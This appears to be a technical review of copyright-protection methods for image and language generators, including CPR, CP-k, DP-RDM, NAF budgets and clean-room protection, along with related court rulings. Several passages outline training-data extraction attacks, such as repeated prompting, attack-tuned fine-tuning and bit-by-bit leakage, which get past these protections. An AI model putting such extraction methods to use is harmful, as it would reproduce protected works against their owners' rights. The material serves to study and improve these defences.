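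CDM's good image quality and its copy protection come from different settings, so even with an exact sampler it would have to give up quality for protection. Averaging eight components equally, the setting that protects against copying, made much worse images than the mixture weights did. But the mixture weights also reproduce any pictures the components have memorized. If one of eight equal components always emitted the same photograph, an exact mixture would emit it an eighth of the time.

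The team shows pictures of Big Ben as evidence of reduced memorization. A component fine-tuned on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs reproduced a training image, and combining that component with another changed the result. They did not count copies over a larger set of prompts.

### Using one model at a time

CPR-KL needs two scores at every step, which Golatkar and colleagues say doubles the computation needed to generate an image. Repeated Langevin steps would add more. To reduce the computation, the researchers propose an approximation called CPR-Choose, which uses the private model at a chosen set of steps, J, and the safe model at all the others.

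The budget depends on J because each denoising step draws the next noisy image from a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction. The probability of a whole path from noise to picture is the product of these steps. When the sampler uses the safe model, that step's probability is the same as under the safe model and adds nothing to the divergence. Only the private steps count:

k = b × Σ_{t in J} 1/σ_t²

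Here σ_t² is the variance of the noise added at step t, and b is a limit on how much the two models' squared errors can differ. If J is empty, the output comes entirely from the safe model and k is 0, while if J contains every step, the private model is used throughout. Halving the number of private steps halves k when σ_t is constant. Samplers usually add less noise towards the end, so late private steps add more to k than early ones.

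The bound also assumes that b is finite. For two normal distributions with different means, the logarithm of the probability ratio grows without limit far from the centre, so their maximum divergence is infinite. The bound therefore holds only if the noisy images stay within a limited range. The paper does not calculate b for any real model.

There are two versions of CPR-Choose:

- **CPR-Alt** alternates between the safe and private models, or uses the private one at some other regular interval.
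- **CPR-Min** uses the model with the larger denoising error at each step. A larger error corresponds to a lower probability, so this imitates the stricter version of CP-Δ, which takes the smaller of two probabilities. The paper doesn't explain how the sampler measures the error during generation, when there is no clean image to compare with. Comparing the errors would also require running both models, which would remove the saving.

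### What the experiments found

The private store contained the 2,000 MSCOCO images with the highest aesthetic scores. Golatkar and colleagues measured TIFA with one, three and five retrieved images. The safe model alone scored 81.4.

| Method | 1 image | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone (w_1 = 1) | 66.45 | 73.81 | 74.96 |
| Mixed score | 80.49 | 82.06 | 82.21 |
| CPR-KL | 83.16 | 82.67 | 82.78 |
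| CPR-Min | 81.92 | 82.02 | 82.25 |
| CPR-Alt | 83.17 | 82.57 | 82.63 |

Prompting with the retrieved images alone made the outputs match the text much less well. All the CPR versions did better than the safe model, by up to 1.77 points. TIFA also rose as the store grew, which suggests that the retrieved images contribute to the gain.

It is surprising that the protected versions beat the unprotected mixed score when they retrieve one image. Golatkar and colleagues attribute this to regularization, but the formulas suggest a simpler explanation. CPR-KL averages the safe score with the mixed score, which already contains the safe score. If the weights add up to 1 and the same safe model supplies both terms, the result is

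(1 − w_1/2) s(x_t, c) + (w_1/2) s(x_t, v)

This is the mixed score with half the weight on the retrieved images, so CPR-KL differs from ordinary weighted retrieval only in its smaller w_1 and its Langevin steps. Retrieval alone scored so badly that reducing its weight could explain much of the improvement. The comparison omits the mixed score at half weight, which would have tested this.

The best scores also came from retrieving one image. According to the paper's introduction, CPR combines several images to keep what they have in common and discard what is unique to each. With one image there is nothing to combine, so all the protection has to come from the safe model.

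To check for copying, the team measured CLIP similarity and found that CPR raised the outputs' similarity to the prompts and lowered their similarity to the retrieved images. Both changes are improvements, but CLIP mainly compares content, and typical similarity can be low even if a few outputs are copies. The extraction studies of Stable Diffusion counted near-copies, but the team did not.

They also estimated the divergence by computing log(p/safe) for generated images, and the largest value fell as they reduced w_1. A rare output outside the sample could have a much higher ratio, so the largest observed value does not establish an upper bound. They acknowledge that they cannot compute the true k because diffusion models do not give exact probabilities.

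### The slower alternative

The experiments compare CPR with CP-k, a rejection-sampling method that Vyas and colleagues designed for models where sampling from CP-Δ is difficult. CP-k generates an output y from an ordinary model p, accepts it if log(p(y)/q(y)) is at most a threshold k for every safe model q, and otherwise tries again. If it accepts a fraction ν of outputs, it needs 1/ν attempts on average, and the guaranteed budget is k + log(1/ν). For example, if it accepts half the outputs, it needs two attempts on average, and the budget is one bit larger than k.

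Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10 after adding many copies of two pictures to the training set. The copies made up about 2% of the set, and the unprotected model reproduced both pictures. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The threshold separated the two pictures cleanly because they had much higher ratios than everything else.

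Golatkar and colleagues found no such separation when they applied CP-k to a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on their private images. The log-ratios were spread almost evenly. With k = 1500, rejection sampling took 5 to 10 times as long as CPR for the same measured level of privacy. CPR's running time is predictable because it never discards a finished image. But CPR doesn't check each output against a threshold as CP-k does, so it relies on its sampler behaving as the proofs assume. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) lists CPR among defences "without a divergence certificate", even though the CPR paper includes NAF proofs.

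Lebensold and colleagues' DP-RDM instead protects the private store by adding random noise to the average of the retrieved embeddings before the generator receives it. Each embedding has length 1, so replacing one of m images moves the average by at most 2/m, and the noise can hide a change of that size. This provides differential privacy regardless of how the generator samples. With face-blurred MSCOCO images as the private store, DP-RDM reached an FID of 10.9, compared with 14.4 using public images only, while answering up to 10,000 requests at ε = 10. That ε is so large that, under the detection bound given earlier, it limits only tests with false-alarm rates below about 1 in 22,000. The method works best with many retrieved images, since a single image would need the most noise.

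### Removal, credit and what the team did not test

Removal is much simpler in CPR than in CDM. The developer deletes the image from the store, along with its caption and embeddings, and later requests cannot retrieve it. This requires no retraining, and the time it takes does not depend on the size of the store. However, for images very unlike the safe model's training data, Golatkar and colleagues suggest training adapters, which the developer would also have to delete.

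The system credits sources by naming the images it retrieved for a request. This credits individual images, which CDM's formula cannot do, but it shows only which images were available to the generator, not how much each one changed the result. The paper does not measure how accurate the credit is. The team could have tested this by removing one retrieved image at a time and generating the picture again from the same starting noise.

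Both removal and copy protection require that the safe model was not trained on the private images. The paper assumes this but does not check whether any of the 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, or copies of them, were in the training data of Stable Diffusion or unCLIP. If any were, removal is incomplete for the same reason as with CDM's backbone, and staying close to the "safe" model no longer prevents copying.

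The team also tested only ordinary benchmark prompts. They did not write prompts to extract an image, send many requests for the same picture, or use a sparse store like the one with the Eiffel Tower. Such tests matter even if the proofs hold, because *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy NAF and still enable verbatim copying.

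## Checking what the copyright guarantee promises

### The size of the budget

A developer who reports only that a generator satisfies NAF has promised very little. If two models share at least one possible output, the Z of the geometric-mean construction is above zero, so the budget −2 log Z is finite and the combined model satisfies NAF for some k. The developer has to report the value of k, and for more than a typical prompt, because CP-Δ's budget changes with the prompt and the average can be low even when a few prompts have very large budgets.

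How small k must be depends on the work. A work's surprisal S is the negative logarithm of the safe model's probability of copying it. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, from May 2026, J. Vijayavallabh proves that a budget K gives a work no protection if K is at least S. This is because we can build a generator that only copies the work by discarding all the safe model's other outputs and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Each of this generator's outputs is 1/P_safe(copy) times as likely as under the safe model, and the logarithm of that ratio is S. The KL divergence and the maximum divergence therefore both equal S, so the generator fits within any budget of S or more.

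Below the threshold, the protection depends heavily on which of the two divergences is used. The table compares them assuming that the safe model copies a work once in a billion attempts, so S is about 20.7 nats.

| Budget K (nats) | Most copying allowed by the maximum divergence | Most copying allowed by the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 6.7 million | 27% |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 52% |
| 15 | 1 in 306 | 75% |
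| 21 | No limit | No limit |

A generator can use up a KL budget K of 10 nats by copying about half the time and behaving like the safe model otherwise. The KL bound on the probability of copying is roughly K/S, so halving K only halves the copying it allows. The maximum-divergence bound is e^(K−S), which shrinks exponentially as K decreases.

CPR-KL falls in the right-hand column. Its developers did not report the surprisal of any private image. Vijayavallabh tested text and did not measure CPR, but the threshold applies to any kind of output.

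An image can infringe copyright without being an exact copy. Cohen cites the US Ninth Circuit's test, under which an ordinary audience must find the works similar in "total concept and feel". Many images could pass that test for any one photograph, so S depends on the safe model's total probability of producing any of them. Counting only exact copies would overestimate S. A 512-by-512 photograph has 786,432 colour values, and the safe model is so unlikely to reproduce them all exactly that a budget of hundreds of bits would look small compared with S. But if a prompt closely describes a simple photograph, the safe model might produce something similar once in 10,000 attempts. S is then 9.2 nats, and a budget of 10 nats guarantees no protection.

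This casts doubt on the budgets in the earlier experiments. When Vyas and colleagues filtered outputs at 500 bits, their theorem ruled out a similar picture only if the safe model would produce it less than once in about 10^150 attempts. The AWS team used a threshold of 1500 in its comparison with CPR. A generator with such a large budget does not necessarily copy. The 500-bit filter did remove the copies in Vyas and colleagues' trial, but the theorem probably did not guarantee that result.

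A developer can estimate S by sampling from the safe model. If N samples contain nothing similar to the work, the safe model's chance of producing something similar is at most 3/N, with 95% confidence. With a maximum-divergence budget of 10 nats, the developer would need about 6.6 million samples to show that the generator copies one work less than 1% of the time on one prompt. For a KL budget of 100 nats or more, Vijayavallabh concludes that no feasible sample is large enough.

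### Many prompts

NAF limits the probability that a single response contains a copy. If that probability is 1%, a user who makes 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of receiving at least one copy. The developer can allow for this by choosing a smaller k. But Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (NeurIPS 2025, revised February 2026) proves that no positive k is small enough if a model leaks its training data in pieces.

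In Cohen's construction, the safe model returns random coin flips. The other model treats the prompt as a position in its training data, stored as a string of bits, and biases the coin towards the bit at that position. With a budget k of 0.1 bits, it can return the right bit 53.6% of the time. A single response reveals little about the bit, but a user who repeats the request about 1,000 times can identify it with 99% confidence, and can recover the whole dataset by doing this for every position. Reducing k only increases the number of requests needed.

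A second proof needs only one prompt and applies to CP-Δ itself. Cohen imagines a training method that stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its unprotected ideas. In his example, the Dr. Seuss book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* is stored under a one-sentence summary. The book is in one half of the training data, so only one of the two models has the entry. Given the summary, that model returns the book with certainty. The other model gives the book a tiny probability and spreads the rest over everything else. CP-Δ can produce only outputs that both models give a nonzero probability. The book is the only such output, so normalizing raises its probability to 1.

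The geometric mean in CPR has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the safe model would emit a photograph once in a billion attempts and the private model half the time, which gave a combined rate of about one in 32,000. If the private model emits it 99.9% of the time, the combined rate rises to one in 1,000, and if the private model always emits it, so does the combination. The theorem still holds then, because the budget has risen to 20.7 nats, the photograph's full surprisal under the safe model. CPR also looks up pictures by description, but its generator produces variations on them, which should keep it from that extreme.

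Ordinary training does not produce models like Cohen's, and he writes that NAF may still provide useful protection in many natural settings.

Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi attacked real diffusion models in a paper at CVPR 2024, where CPR also appeared. By Cohen's account, they fine-tuned a model repeatedly on a target picture and protected the model with a version of CP-k. They then sent the same prompt many times and kept the output closest to the target. With prompts written for the attack, repetition raised the chance of a copy from less than 10% to more than 75%.

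Cohen doubts that this was a fair test of CP-k. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi generated a batch of samples and kept a fixed share with the lowest ratios, instead of fixing the threshold, so the theorem does not apply as written. Cohen still considers their results strong evidence that CP-k has weaknesses.

Fine-tuning can also make the budget very large. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) found this for language models in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction*. A model fine-tuned on a small dataset often puts most of its probability on one memorized continuation. In their example, one model gives a memorized token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 91%, while the other spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. The stricter version of CP-Δ still gives the memorized token a probability of 53%.

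Segal and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open language model, on mathematical abstracts. For about one input in a hundred, the budget was 11.6 nats or more, enough for the combined model to make a token 100,000 times as likely as one of the two models it combines would. They also extracted training data from language models protected by existing NAF methods. Their own method, which resets most token probabilities to those of the model before fine-tuning, has a far smaller budget, but they measure it with a different divergence. CDM's text-to-image components learned from only 1,000 images each, so combining them could have the same problem.

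### Whether the safe model is safe

The NAF bound doesn't protect against copying if the safe model also copies. Suppose the same photograph is in both halves of a split training set, and the models trained on those halves each reproduce it 50% of the time. If the models otherwise agree, their geometric mean also reproduces it 50% of the time, even though the budget is zero, the best possible value.

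Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because a parody, a crop or a T-shirt mock-up can contain the same protected expression. Cohen calls a dataset "golden" if at most one item in it derives from any one copyrighted work. Such a dataset can contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It can contain many parodies of the *Mona Lisa* because the painting is out of copyright. Cohen disagrees with Vyas and colleagues' suggestion that a dataset of licensed and uncopyrighted material would yield a safe model, because a generator could learn an unlicensed work from its licensed derivatives.

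A test in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) has the same difficulty. Under this test, an output is a violation if the generator can produce it from the full collection but not after some protected work is removed. If a photograph appears twice, removing either copy leaves the other in place, so the test misses the violation. An extended version removes groups of works, such as a photographer's portfolio, but it would catch this violation only if someone had put both copies in the same group.

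Candidate safe models can be vetted, at least for text. Vijayavallabh gave models the openings of protected passages and checked whether they continued them nearly word for word. Six models passed. Two versions of OLMo 2 failed even though their training data are public. One reproduced up to 2 of 50 passages, and the other up to 6. CPR's safe model is a version of Stable Diffusion, and researchers have extracted training images from an earlier version.

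### What copyright law compares

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2024), object that courts would not compare a generator with a model that had no access to the work. A person who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees. If an output is substantially similar to a training picture, the defendant had access to that picture through the model, regardless of what a safe model would have produced. He thinks NAF helps legally only by making similar outputs rare.

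In *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?*, Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran object more broadly that NAF and differential privacy are too strict, because they also restrict lawful uses such as borrowing ideas, drawing on public-domain works and fair use, and too lenient, because they can miss expression that recurs across many works. Cohen accepts both points but calls the idea that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy a straw man. He wants a condition that is sufficient to avoid infringement. An overly strict condition still prevents copying, though it rules out some lawful outputs, but an overly lenient one does not, so he requires golden data. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) instead recommends examining a model's outputs to measure the harms that copyright law recognizes.

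Removal is also limited as a legal remedy. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that removing a work from the training data may not stop a generator from producing similar ones. Deleting an illustrator's CDM component might therefore satisfy an order to destroy copies held in the weights, but not an order to stop producing lookalikes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have asked for models to be destroyed in many cases, and warns that unlearning is not a simple alternative.

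Courts disagree about whether a model can itself be a copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty has since taken its claim to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were reproductions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno in July 2026, comparing the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly. In the United States, the Third Circuit has ruled against a legal research startup but stressed that the case did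 not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, which concerns a chatbot that retrieves news articles. Its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November. He considers training generally lawful, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). For retrieval, he would ask whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, such as by bypassing a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognizably that readers no longer need the original.

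Under the Munich rulings, a CDM component that had memorized a photograph could be an infringing copy even if equal averaging kept the photograph out of every output. CPR's weights contain nothing learned from the private images, provided the safe model is safe, but its store holds complete copies of those images, and the developer would presumably need permission for them. Szpunar's second question is close to the one CPR is meant to address, although his opinion concerns the rights of press publishers, not photographers.

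### Proposed repairs

Cohen's alternative to NAF, clean-room protection, covers everything a user does with a model, including sending many prompts or describing a work's ideas. He compares the real situation with a "clean room", in which the same user works with a model trained without the protected work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user with at most a β chance of copying in the clean room has at most a κ chance of copying in reality.

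Cohen proves that differentially private training on golden data has this property. Removing a protected work from golden data changes at most one training item. Differential privacy limits how much that can change the probability of any event, even one that depends on a long series of prompts. Adding up the risk over N protected works gives, apart from a small allowance,

κ = (e^ε N + 1) β

With ε = 5, 20,000 works and an acceptable risk of 1%, β must be about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so this is only just within reach. His own example is too optimistic, because he gives a β of about one in a million for 200,000 works and a risk of 10%, while the formula gives about one in 300 million.

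Cohen considers golden data hopeless for pretraining a large model but feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items. That would be enough to fine-tune CDM components on a backbone that is itself safe. Nobody can check how likely a user was to copy in the clean room, so he proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays damages if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can establish this by examining the data.

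Two other methods, both tested on text, keep NAF but change how the system uses its budget. He and colleagues introduced anchored decoding in 2026. It starts from a safe language model and lets a stronger, possibly contaminated model influence each token. The resulting divergence counts against a budget that grows with the length of the response. At the developers' setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats. Vijayavallabh, who proposes the other method, tested 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each. Their median surprisal was about 205 nats, and the 600-nat budget exceeded the surprisal of every passage.

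At 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee did set a limit, allowing a typical 50-token passage to appear at most 63% of the time, but a language model judge rated the output no better than the safe model's. In a separate test, copying began when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the surprisal per token, so the threshold theorem roughly predicted where copying would begin in practice.

Vijayavallabh's method generates n complete drafts with the safe model and delivers one. An output can appear only if it was among the drafts, so it is at most n times as likely as under the safe model. The budget is log n, or about 4.2 nats for 64 drafts, regardless of the length of the output or how the system chooses among the drafts. Over m requests, it grows to m log n. In tests on 100 protected passages, no near-verbatim copy appeared, even when the system chose the draft with the highest probability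 under a model that had memorized the passages. On a server running only the safe model, 64 drafts took about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding. The method cannot add abilities the safe model lacks.

The proof also applies to images. A service could generate 64 pictures with a safe model and deliver the one closest to the retrieved private images. This would require neither the Langevin steps nor the smoothness assumptions of CPR-KL. But choosing the closest picture favours lookalikes. If the safe model produced a lookalike once in 10,000 attempts, choosing among 64 pictures could raise the rate to about once in 156.
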